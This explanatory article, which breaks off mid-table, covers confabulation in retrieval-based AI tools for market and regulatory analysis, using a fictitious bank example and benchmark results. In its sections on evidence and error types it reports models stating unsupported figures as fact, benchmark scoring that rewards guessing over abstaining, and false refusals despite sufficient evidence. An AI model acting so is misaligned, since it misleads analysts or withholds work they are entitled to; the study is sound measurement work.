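# Confabulation in retrieval-based AI tools for market and regulatory analysis, and how to measure its rate

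## What confabulation is and how a retrieval-based analysis tool works

Banks, brokers, fund managers and their compliance departments use generative AI tools to answer questions about companies, markets and rules. When a user types a question in ordinary language, the tool searches a collection of filings, market data, regulations and internal policies. A large language model, a program that produces text one word or word-piece at a time, then writes an answer from the search results. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It gives the model material missing from its training data and lets readers trace citations back to the documents. Some answers still contain statements that are false or unsupported by the documents, stated as confidently as the rest. The technical name for this fault is confabulation, though most people call it "hallucination".

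The tools are common enough for regulators to track them. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, lists the uses of generative AI it sees among its member firms in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025), the top use is summarization and information extraction, the list also includes question answering, and the risks include hallucination.

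### The wide and the narrow sense of the word

In its profile of generative AI risks, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines confabulation as the "production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the system wrote earlier in the same context. This broader definition suits RAG because the retrieved documents are part of the input, so an answer that departs from them counts as confabulation whether or not it is true.

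NIST uses the term "confabulation" and treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial. A footnote says some commenters object to both words because they ascribe human characteristics to software, which NIST also counts as a risk. "Confabulation" has human associations too, since clinicians use it for patients who fill gaps in memory with invented events. But it at least describes the production of false content, while "hallucination" suggests a fault of perception.

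Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to sample words. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, even though its instructions are identical. In a blog post of the same title, OATML (2024), the Oxford group behind the work, suggests testing for this by asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer changes.

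This narrow sense excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these because they think different mechanisms need different remedies, which is reasonable for people who build detectors but suits a compliance officer less well. Suppose a model's training data ended before a rule changed, and the model gives the old threshold every time. Ten runs would produce the same wrong answer, which would not count as confabulation in the narrow sense, but the officer would still have relied on a wrong figure. The wide sense is more useful for measuring analysis tools. It defines confabulation as false or unsupported content that an AI system states as if it were fact.

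### Why language models guess

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the words that come next in a very large body of text. The procedure does not check whether sentences are true, so a fluent continuation with the wrong date can score nearly as well as one with the right date.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate the result by asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's date of birth and instructing it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

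Their explanation goes by way of an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Take a test set that is half true statements and half random errors. Any language model can serve as the sorter, if one labels a statement valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a set threshold. The paper proves that a model's rate of generating errors, err, has a floor that depends on its rate of sorting mistakes, err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"):

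err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. When both terms are small, the floor is roughly twice the sorting error. Spelling follows patterns, so sorting is easy and the floor is low. Birthdays have no pattern to learn, and for such facts the paper derives a floor of about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. A mid-sized bank's capital ratio for a single quarter seems much closer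 to the birthday case than to the spelling case.

The theorem applies to pretrained models in a simplified setting, before the later training that turns them into products, and it doesn't give an error rate for any commercial tool. Later training can teach a model to abstain by answering "I don't know" or saying that the sources do not settle the question. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so even a poor guess has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, answering has a better expected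 score than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later measured this effect in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and the system abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but it raised a score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. A developer who compared the two versions on accuracy alone would have chosen the one without the safeguard.

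Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that even with search, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds no clear answer. Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. It also says accuracy will never reach 100%, however good the search, because some questions have no available answer.

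### What an analyst's question demands

The following example, in which the bank, its regulator and its rulebook are fictitious, shows how exacting the work is. An analyst asks a tool for Northmere Bank's common equity tier 1 ratio at 30 June 2026 and the minimum ratio the bank had to meet on that date. The ratio divides a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' equity, by its assets, weighted for risk.

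The bank's half-year report gives capital of $5.9 billion and risk-weighted assets of $50 billion, so its capital ratio is 11.8%. The next column gives the ratio for 31 December 2025, which was 12.3%. Rule 4.1 of the rulebook sets a general minimum of 8.0% until 31 March 2026 and 8.5% from 1 April. Under Rule 4.3, banks that the regulator names in Schedule B, including Northmere, must hold one percentage point more. The right answer is therefore 11.8% against a minimum of 9.5%, with 2.3 points to spare.

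Several wrong answers look as plausible as the right one. A ratio of 12.3% is for the right bank and measure, but from six months too early. A minimum of 8.5% comes from applying the current general rule without the exception, and 9.0% comes from adding the exception to the superseded rule. None of these numbers would make a reader suspicious, and each can be traced to an actual line in one of the fictional Northmere documents.

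Much market and regulatory work depends on context. A figure is useful only with its entity, unit and period. A rule applies only between certain dates, and the sentence that decides a case may be in an exception, or in a schedule that the main rule mentions only by number. Rules also change, and FINRA reminds firms to keep up with new and amended requirements and to revise their written supervisory procedures accordingly. NIST regards confabulation as especially relevant in domains that demand contextual knowledge or expertise, and in long answers to open-ended prompts. Both conditions apply when an analyst asks for a briefing on a bank's capital position.

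### From documents to a cited answer

A basic RAG tool would handle the Northmere question in seven steps. The first two take place before anyone asks anything.

1. Software splits the documents into passages, such as one rule or one paragraph of a filing.
2. It builds an index. One common method uses a second model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects near one another. A keyword index, which records where each word occurs, can sit alongside.
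3. When the question arrives, the software converts it into an embedding too and searches for the nearest passages, or for passages that share its words.
4. It ranks the candidates by relevance and keeps the top few.
5. It puts those passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, together with the question and some instructions. These may tell the model to use only the passages and to abstain if they do not settle the matter.
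6. The model writes the answer.
7. The tool attaches citations. Either the model generates them along with the text, or separate software matches sentences to passages afterwards.

In the sixth step, the model is still predicting words. The passages make some continuations far more probable, so "11.8%" becomes likely once the half-year report is in the prompt, but they do not restrict the output to their contents. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, which describes the same design in hospitals, notes that RAG does not change the model's weights, the parameters set during training. Whatever the model absorbed about capital rules in training can therefore still appear in the answer. The citations need the same caution as the text, since NIST includes invented citations among the things a system can confabulate.

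This pipeline searches once. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer designs, describes a shift to agents, systems in which the model's output controls the search. At each turn of a loop, the model chooses to retrieve something, reason about what it has, call a tool such as a calculator or a database, or stop. The result goes into a working memory, which shapes the next choice. The loop ends when the model chooses to stop or reaches a turn limit, and the model then writes its answer from the working memory.

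For Northmere, the difference could determine the answer. A single search on "capital ratio" and "minimum" would probably find the half-year report and Rule 4.1, but it could easily miss Schedule B, which lists bank names and doesn't mention capital. An agent can retrieve Rule 4.3, find the reference to Schedule B, and search for it. It can also discard an old copy of the rulebook and look for the current one, and use a calculator to divide 5.9 by 50, add 1.0 to 8.5, and subtract 9.5 from 11.8. Each extra turn takes time and computing, and Mishra and colleagues warn that having the loop doesn't guarantee a sound result.

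Agents also make it harder to trace an answer to its sources. The 2.3 points of headroom appear in no document. They come from subtracting one sourced figure from another, so anyone checking the claim needs the record of the calculation as well as the passages.

### Grounded and correct

Checking an answer means checking its claims, which are the smallest statements that can be verified on their own. A claim is grounded if the retrieved material supports it, even if that material is wrong. It is correct if it is true at the date in question, even if the retrieved material doesn't contain it. A claim answering the second half of the analyst's question, on the minimum at 30 June 2026, could be both grounded and correct, grounded but incorrect, correct but ungrounded, or neither.

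| | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The search returns the current Rule 4.1, Rule 4.3 and Schedule B. The answer gives 9.5%. | The search returns an old copy of Rule 4.1 that bears no end date, with Rule 4.3 and Schedule B. The answer gives 9.0%. |
| **Not grounded** | The search returns only the half-year report, which does not mention the minimum. The answer gives 9.5%, from the model's training or by luck. | The search returns the current Rule 4.1, Rule 4.3 and Schedule B. The answer gives 10.5%, which does not follow from them. |

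Only the top-left answer is free of confabulation in the wide sense. Of the others, the 10.5% is the easiest to catch, because anyone who opens the cited rules will see that they lead to a different number. The 9.0% is harder to catch. Its citations support it and the addition is right, so a checker who compares the answer with the retrieved passages will pass it. Only someone who knows that the rule changed on 1 April will object. The ungrounded 9.5% does no harm here, but the analyst cannot tell it from a wrong figure produced in the same way.

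With only the half-year report in its prompt, the tool could also have answered that its sources do not give the minimum. The table has no cell for this abstention because the answer makes no claim about what the minimum is.

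## Why answers still contain confabulation when sources are retrieved

Retrieval reduces confabulation. The clearest evidence comes from tests that run the same model with and without search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on hard questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-ups to each question. The models were told to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic checker fetched the cited sources and compared a sample of the claims with them. For programming, where answers rarely cite anything, it counted answers that used invented packages or functions.

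| Share that failed (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (claims) | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers (claims) | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming (answers) | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

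Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal cases, the subject closest to compliance work, and Opus's rose slightly on programming, though both rises could be chance. Fan and colleagues picked questions that current models find hard, so a bank can't estimate its own rate from this table.

Retrieval seems to help less with financial rules. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe in *ComplianceNLP* a system that compares new financial rules with a bank's internal policies. As a baseline, they tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on regulatory questions. Its share of exactly matching answers was 43.7% without retrieval and 48.1% with it.

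Search also reduces some types of error much more than others. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated bad references, where the source is wrong or doesn't exist, from unsupported content, where the source is real but doesn't support the claim. For GPT-5.2, search cut bad references from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, but unsupported content only fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. This is partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they could cite a paper without having its full text.

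### When the search misses the rule

Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) measured the search step by itself in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their software searched 13,705 passages for each of 3,191 questions from ObliQA, a dataset built from the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. With embeddings from LegalBERT, a small model pretrained on legal text, a correct passage appeared in the top ten results in 25.6% of cases. Their best pipeline reached 77.4%.

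The researchers reached this result in three steps. First, they rewrote each question as a statement, hid about 80% of its words, and trained the model to restore them using the passage that answers the question. This taught the model to connect a rule with the claims it supports, and raised the figure to 49.5%. Next, they trained the model to place each question's embedding near its own passage and away from the other passages in the same training batch, which raised the figure to 73.2%. Finally, they added a keyword score, BM25, with a weight of one fifth. Exact words matter in rulebooks because a question may depend on a rule number or a defined term. Adding BM25 mostly moved correct passages further up the list.

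Most firms would see a smaller gain than this, because the starting point, LegalBERT, had no training for search. BM25 alone found the right passage in 67.8% of cases, and E5-large-v2, the best general-purpose embedding model in the comparison, found it in 75.8%. The fully adapted model beat E5-large-v2 by 1.6 points, though it is about a third of the size.

Rulebooks are hard to search because provisions in different chapters often use nearly the same words and differ only in whom they cover or exempt. When Deußer and colleagues checked their training and evaluation questions for duplicates, a similarity test flagged 139 pairs, but inspection showed that these were separate obligations in similar wording, such as liquidity stress tests required under several different rules. Embeddings group such texts together, even though retrieval requires distinguishing them.

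Searches of company filings can also confuse periods and measures. In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, Shu, Liu and Xie (2026) trained their search model on deliberate look-alikes: the right measure from the wrong year, a related measure from the right year, a business segment in place of the whole company, and another company's figure. This raised the share of needed passages in the top five results by 9.71 percentage points over a generic embedding model. Such training should help a tool distinguish Northmere's 11.8% from the 12.3% in the next column.

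Deußer and colleagues also tried training on look-alike passages, but dropped them because the search got worse in development runs. In ObliQA, a passage that closely resembles the right one is often also a right answer, and training made the search rank it lower. The two results are compatible because a question about one bank's ratio on one date has one right figure, while several provisions may bear on what a bank must do. A firm that searches both filings and rules may need to train separately for each.

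A search can also return a superseded version of the right rule. In the Northmere example, the old Rule 4.1 matches the analyst's question as well as the current one does, so a better embedding model won't help. Storing start and end dates with every passage and filtering on them before ranking can exclude old versions, but it would have failed in the example because the old copy had no end date. There are few measurements of this failure. Guo and colleagues report a related one, a delay of about 18 hours before new provisions enter their system's map of the rules. Their software also scored lower at resolving cross-references in Basel III, the international bank capital accord, where references run across successive revisions, than in US securities rules (81.2 against 89.7 out of 100).

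Retrieval misses the most when rules cross-reference each other. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) built 231 questions on Korean rules for publicly funded research, which span five layers from statute to manual. With ordinary embedding search, the top ten results contained every governing article for 85.4% of the questions that needed a single article, but for 5.3% of the hardest questions, where the answer depends on a condition and usually on more than one document.

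To remedy this, their software takes the first results, adds the articles that they cite or that cite them, and ranks the enlarged set again. This step raised full coverage from 39.0% to 43.3% over all questions. The complete system, which also ranks against three versions of the question, reached 45.9% overall but only 10.5% on the hardest questions. The Northmere question looks more like the hardest questions than the single-article kind, because its exception is in one rule and its list of banks is in a schedule. The ObliQA figure of 77.4% probably overstates performance on such questions, because Deußer and colleagues, to keep training and evaluation documents apart, had to discard many questions that draw on several passages.

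Guo and colleagues report that their system's finished output was grounded 97.1% of the time for obligations with no cross-references, 93.4% with one, 89.8% with two and 84.6% with three or more. The ungrounded share grows about fivefold, from 2.9% to 15.4%. For nested conditions that span several articles, they estimate grounding at about 79%, from only 38 cases. The figures do not show whether the system missed a passage or misread it.

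Guo and colleagues' system already includes a remedy, a graph that links each of 12,847 provisions to the provisions it cites. The system ranks passages higher when they are closer in the graph to the query's source provision. When the researchers switched this off, exact matches on regulatory questions fell from 52.8% to 47.6%. Two experts listed the cross-references in 150 provisions by hand, and the graph held an estimated 87.3% of them, so about one in eight was missing.

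### How much of the rate comes from the search

Separating errors caused by retrieval from errors caused by the model requires a test of whether the retrieved material was enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides one. Context is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The test requires only the question and the passages, not the correct answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

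Under this definition, sufficient context can support a wrong answer, so the superseded Rule 4.1, together with Rule 4.3 and Schedule B, would count as sufficient. A person or model that sees only the current Rule 4.1 could also easily call it sufficient if nothing in it points to the exception in Rule 4.3. Context for rulebook questions is therefore likely to be labeled sufficient too often.

With such labels, the share of answers that contain a confabulation splits into two parts:

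rate = P(sufficient) × P(confabulation if sufficient) + P(insufficient) × P(confabulation if insufficient)

Suppose a tool retrieves sufficient context for 77% of questions and confabulates in 3% of those answers. For the other 23% of questions, it confabulates 30% of the time. These figures are invented. The rate is then

0.77 × 3% + 0.23 × 30% = 2.3% + 6.9% = 9.2%

Three quarters of the confabulations come from the questions with insufficient context, which make up less than a quarter of the total. If better search raised the share of questions with sufficient context to 90%, the overall confabulation rate would fall to 2.7% + 3.0% = 5.7%. A team could do slightly better without changing the search, by getting the tool to abstain more often when context is insufficient. If that cut the confabulation rate on those questions from 30% to 10%, the overall rate would be 2.3% + 2.3% = 4.6%. Perfect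 search would still leave a rate of 3%, because the tool sometimes confabulates even when context is sufficient.

The 77% is close to the best ObliQA result, but the two measure different things, because a top-ten list can contain one right passage and lack a second that the answer needs. The other terms may also change when the search improves. The questions that still lack sufficient context may be the hardest ones, and a longer list of passages includes more similar passages for the model to confuse.

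The gap between 3% and 30% is also invented, but a similar gap has appeared in tests. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on records of simulated sessions at a computer terminal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 erred on 23.1% of the questions that tested whether it would admit uncertainty, and on between 0.9% and 2.8% of questions in each of the other four categories. Terminal sessions are very different from capital rules, but the result suggests that a strong recent model can read a long record accurately and still answer questions when the record doesn't provide enough information.

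### Answering without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues found that retrieved passages make models less likely to abstain. With retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is expected, since the passages often contained the answer. But when they did not, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required combining several facts. Joren and colleagues suspect that any context raises a model's confidence. These models are from 2024, but GPT-5.5's result in *HalluWorld* suggests that the weakness persists in newer models.

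Obscure subjects seem riskier than fictitious ones. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and papers and about real but little-known ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and made more errors on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues guess that obscure items leave enough of a trace in the training data for a model to attempt an answer. The same is probably true of a mid-sized bank.

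The simplest remedy is to make the tool abstain whenever a checking model labels the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues advise against this because the models they tested answered correctly in 35–62% of such cases. Some correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the passages supplied part of the answer and the model's training supplied the rest. The objection is fair for a general search engine but weaker for a compliance tool, because a compliance officer cannot rely on a correct answer that has no source.

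Their own remedy abstains more selectively. A small statistical model uses the sufficiency label and the language model's estimate of its chance of being right to predict how likely the answer is to be wrong. The tool abstains when that likelihood exceeds a chosen threshold. This raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions the tool still answered, depending on the model and the questions. It did not help Gemma 27B, an open-weight Google model, on a question set where that model was right only 18.4% of the time.

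Training a model to abstain has worked less well. Joren and colleagues replaced some of the answers in the training examples with "I don't know". The open-weight model Mistral 3 then abstained more but gave fewer right answers, and the retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Deußer and colleagues tried retrieval-aware fine-tuning. In 70% of their training examples, the right passage was mixed with irrelevant ones, and in the other 30% every passage was irrelevant. They instructed the larger model that wrote the target answers to say when the documents did not settle the question. All three models they could adapt scored better on the Abu Dhabi rules, though the measure has serious faults. Two of the three scored worse on Australian case law, so a firm that works under several regimes will probably need to train for each.

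It isn't clear whether extended reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, helps with abstention. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning on, but saw the opposite trend in the DeepSeek models. *HalluWorld* concludes that reasoning mostly interferes with abstention. A firm would have to test this on the model it uses.

### Errors that remain when the evidence is there

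Even with perfect search, the 3% in the worked example would remain, because the retrieved passages only change the probabilities of the words that follow. The model can still fail to find the right line, copy it accurately, attach it to the right date or combine it with other lines. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) counts errors that models made despite having enough information. With 32,000 tokens (words or word-pieces) of documents in the prompt, the open-weight model GLM-4.5 was right 94.7% of the time. It invented nothing when asked about entities that did not exist, so its errors came from questions that a single document answered.

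Models sometimes report facts they recall from training instead of what the retrieved sources show. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore databases and report what they found, then counted findings that were true but did not follow from the data. On data from 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file, such findings made up 4.98% of the total for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 2.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models tested had none. The count includes only true findings, so it misses recalled facts that are out of date.

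A second check, after the answer is written, can remove some of these claims. Guo and colleagues ran their system's output through MiniCheck, a small model that tests statements against documents, and dropped justifications that failed the test. Grounding was 94.2% with this filter and 86.7% without it. Part of that gain comes from using the same model to filter and score the output.

Wrong dates are a persistent fault in financial answers. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*. The retrieved document listed earnings per share of 70.86 yuan for the distiller Kweichow Moutai as of 31 March 2025. The model, Qwen3-8B, copied the figure correctly but dated it 15 May.

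Yin and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained models to make fewer such errors. A larger model split each answer into facts with four parts (entity, measure, value and date) and checked every fact against the documents. The reward fell with each unsupported fact. Because a model could avoid errors by saying less, they added a second reward for giving at least as many facts as the original model. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score for faithfulness to the documents from 86.5 to 89.5 out of 100 on a public set of questions and from 90.2 to 93.3 on the company's own. Of the remaining errors on the company's set, 55% were missing dates, 28% were wrong dates (often from converting financial years to calendar years) and 17% were wrong numbers (mostly from rounding).

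Another way to deal with periods and units is to query a database instead of reading documents. Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, connected GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to the databases of the data vendor LSEG. To fetch a balance sheet, the model has to fill in the company, the period and the scale of the figures as separate fields, so it never has to pick the right column out of a page. It answered 69.7% of 990 questions on company financials correctly, and 73.8% of those for which it had fetched relevant data. On other topics, where many questions depend on text, it answered 50% correctly. Mansouri and colleagues did not run a document-based tool on the same questions, so their figures do not show which approach is better. They also note that many test questions leave out the period because their writers had one report in mind, and a database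 that covers every period cannot show which one was meant.

Arithmetic errors have the most effective remedy. In Shu and colleagues' base system, faulty calculation caused 38.8% of the errors. They had the model write a short program for each calculation and then ran it, which cut arithmetic errors by 88.0%. That would remove about a third of all the base system's errors. The largest group left was mistakes in extracting data, at 29.6%, which a program can't catch because it will still compute a capital ratio from the wrong capital figure. The complete system answered 76.81% of questions correctly on FinQA, a standard question set built from company reports.

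Citations can be wrong even when every necessary passage has been retrieved. Ju and Lee argue that models usually write the answer first and add the citations afterwards, so a claim may be attributed to a rule that the model didn't use to produce it. They reversed the order by having the model fill in a form that lists each rule first, followed by the claims based on it. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, the share of cited articles that were correct rose from 57.0% to 68.0%, while the share of governing articles that the answer cited fell from 56.3% to 53.6%. Ju and Lee accept this trade-off because they consider a false legal citation worse than a missing one. But almost a third of the citations were still wrong, and the form cannot prevent a model from listing a claim under a rule that doesn't support it.

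### Errors carried from one step to the next

An agent that searches several times can recover from a poor first search, but it can also build on its own mistakes. If each step were right 98% of the time (an illustrative figure) and nothing caught the errors, a six-step task would be right at every step only 89% of the time. Mishra and colleagues list this compounding of errors among the main risks of agents.

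Errors have also persisted in this way in related settings. In Fan and colleagues' three-turn conversations, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared in later ones, and error rates rose from turn to turn on subjects that required citations. Guo and colleagues' system, which passes its output through fixed stages, carried extraction errors forward in 12.3% of cases. These errors lowered its score for finding gaps in a bank's policies from 87.7 to 83.4, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

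The usual remedy is to check each draft answer before returning it. Shu and colleagues' system tests the draft against the evidence and, if it fails, rewrites the search and tries again. The whole system beat the strongest comparison system by 5.62 to 9.32 points on three sets of financial questions. But it accepts a draft that fails the check if the draft's confidence score is high enough, which lets through the confident errors that matter most here. It also returns an answer when it runs out of rounds, though an abstention would serve a compliance officer better.

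## Deciding what counts as a confabulation and what to divide by

Anyone measuring a confabulation rate has to decide first what counts as an error, whether to count by claim or by answer, and what total to divide by. A vendor that reports a 5% rate may mean 5% of claims, 5% of answers or 5% of the questions that the tool failed to answer correctly. The figure may also include refusals, or true statements without a source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that benchmarks define hallucination differently, which makes their rates very hard to compare fairly.

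### Types of error in financial answers

In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort errors in Korean financial conversations into five types. They first check whether the retrieved passages and the earlier conversation contain enough evidence to answer the question. Four of the types apply when there is enough evidence. The fifth is giving any answer when there isn't, because the tool should then abstain. The examples below use Northmere Bank.

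| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | The answer conflicts with the passages or with an earlier turn. | The prompt contains the current Rule 4.1, Rule 4.3 and Schedule B. The answer gives a minimum of 10.5%. |
| Unverifiable | The answer adds something that the passages do not support. | The answer adds that the regulator will raise the minimum next year. No passage mentions this. |
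| Irrelevant | The facts are in the documents but do not answer the question. | The analyst asks for the June ratio. The answer gives only the December ratio, correctly dated. |
| False refusal | The tool declines to answer despite having the evidence. | The prompt contains all three provisions. The tool replies that its sources do not give the minimum. |
| False acceptance | The tool answers without having the evidence. | The prompt contains only the half-year report. The answer gives a minimum of 9.5%. |

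Contradictions include wrong numbers, confusion between similar financial terms, and changes to qualifiers such as "only", "minimum" or "within". A changed qualifier is easy to miss and can reverse the meaning of a rule. Assessors found all five types in an internal field test of a live Korean service.

Small, plausible errors like these seem to be common in rule-like text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested answers about European guidelines on heart disease. Of the 59 audit entries that experts confirmed as hallucinations, 42.4% had a wrong numerical threshold and 23.7% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only 10.2% attributed a statement to a source that had not made it.

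It also helps to record what each error is about. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) sort errors in answers about US company filings into categories such as entity, number, date and rule. They warn that an overall score can hide the fact that a check catches altered numbers but misses invented obligations. But type labels do not transfer well between studies. Contradictions are the most common errors in *K-FinHallu*, but only 0.8% of the errors in PHANTOM, the set of filing questions that Chen and colleagues used. PHANTOM's creators put 81.3% under "misrepresentation", which probably covers much of what Cho and colleagues would call contradictory.

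### Whether refusals belong in the count

Cho and colleagues also had two models answer the same 404 questions and a third model label the answers. Their results depend heavily on how refusals are treated.

| Errors counted | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All five types | 214 (53.0%) | 68 (16.8%) |
| All except false refusals | 28 (6.9%) | 65 (16.1%) |
| Contradictory, unverifiable and irrelevant only | 14 (3.5%) | 21 (5.2%) |

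GPT-4o's error rate is three times Gemini's if false refusals count as errors, but less than half of Gemini's if they don't. False refusals should be counted separately because they waste an analyst's time but don't put wrong figures into a report. False acceptances belong in the confabulation rate because the tool presents something its sources don't support. An irrelevant answer whose claims are all true and grounded is a different kind of fault. Under these definitions, the confabulation rate is 6.7% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for Gemini.

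Wrong answers that express doubt are harder to classify. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only confident errors should count, because expressed doubt warns the reader to check. They found that 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared test for hallucination detectors, also labels a hesitant wrong answer as an error but not a hallucination.

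This fits the definition of confabulation as content stated as if it were fact. But the doubt has to be attached to the claim itself. An analyst can work out what to check from "The minimum may be 8.5%, but I could not find Schedule B", but not from a standard footer about AI making mistakes. Papers also use the term differently. Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that persist however one rephrases the question, which is nearly the opposite of the narrow sense that Farquhar and colleagues gave it.

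Abstentions also affect the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models 6,000 questions without retrieval and told them to answer only if confident. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The second figure is a share of the remaining 61% of questions, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of the whole set. The other rates in this table are calculated from the published ones, and the last row ignores partly correct answers.

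| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Questions not answered correctly | 81% | 26% |
| All questions | 49% | 22% |
| Questions attempted | about 56% | about 58% |

Haiku looks far safer on the first measure because it abstained much more often. When it answered, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from the denominator of its main hallucination rate, so its figures resemble the last row more than the first.

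Refusals can also make a response-level confabulation rate misleadingly low. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of invented software packages in AI-written code, found refusal rates between 1.27% and 31.51%. A refusal contains no package names, so it lowers the rate per response but not the rate per package mention. Similarly, a tool that confabulates in 10% of its substantive answers and refuses 30% of questions has a response-level rate of only 7%. Publishing the number of justified abstentions and false refusals alongside the rate lets readers correct for this.

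### Checking the record first, then outside evidence

Open-ended financial work often has no answer key, so Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) audited individual claims in *AgenticFinBench*. They took 230 tasks from real requests, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English, ranging from looking up a fact to valuing a company. They ran each task on 18 configurations, each combining a model, a reasoning setting and a harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools).

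A model split each of the 4,140 answers into claims, leaving out forecasts, opinions and recommendations. A second model then audited the claims in two stages, first searching the complete record of the run for support. Retrieved text, tool outputs and calculations from recorded figures counted as support, but the tested model's own reasoning and restatements did not. The record had to support the whole claim, including its period, unit and qualifiers.

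In the second stage, the auditor judged whether the claim was true. It could reuse reliable material from the record, and it searched for outside sources when that material was insufficient or conflicting. It had to open the full source rather than rely on a search snippet. It could refute a claim only with directly conflicting evidence for the same period. If it merely found no support, the claim remained unverified. The two stages give four outcomes.

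| Outcome | Support in the system's own record | Verdict on truth |
|---|---|---|
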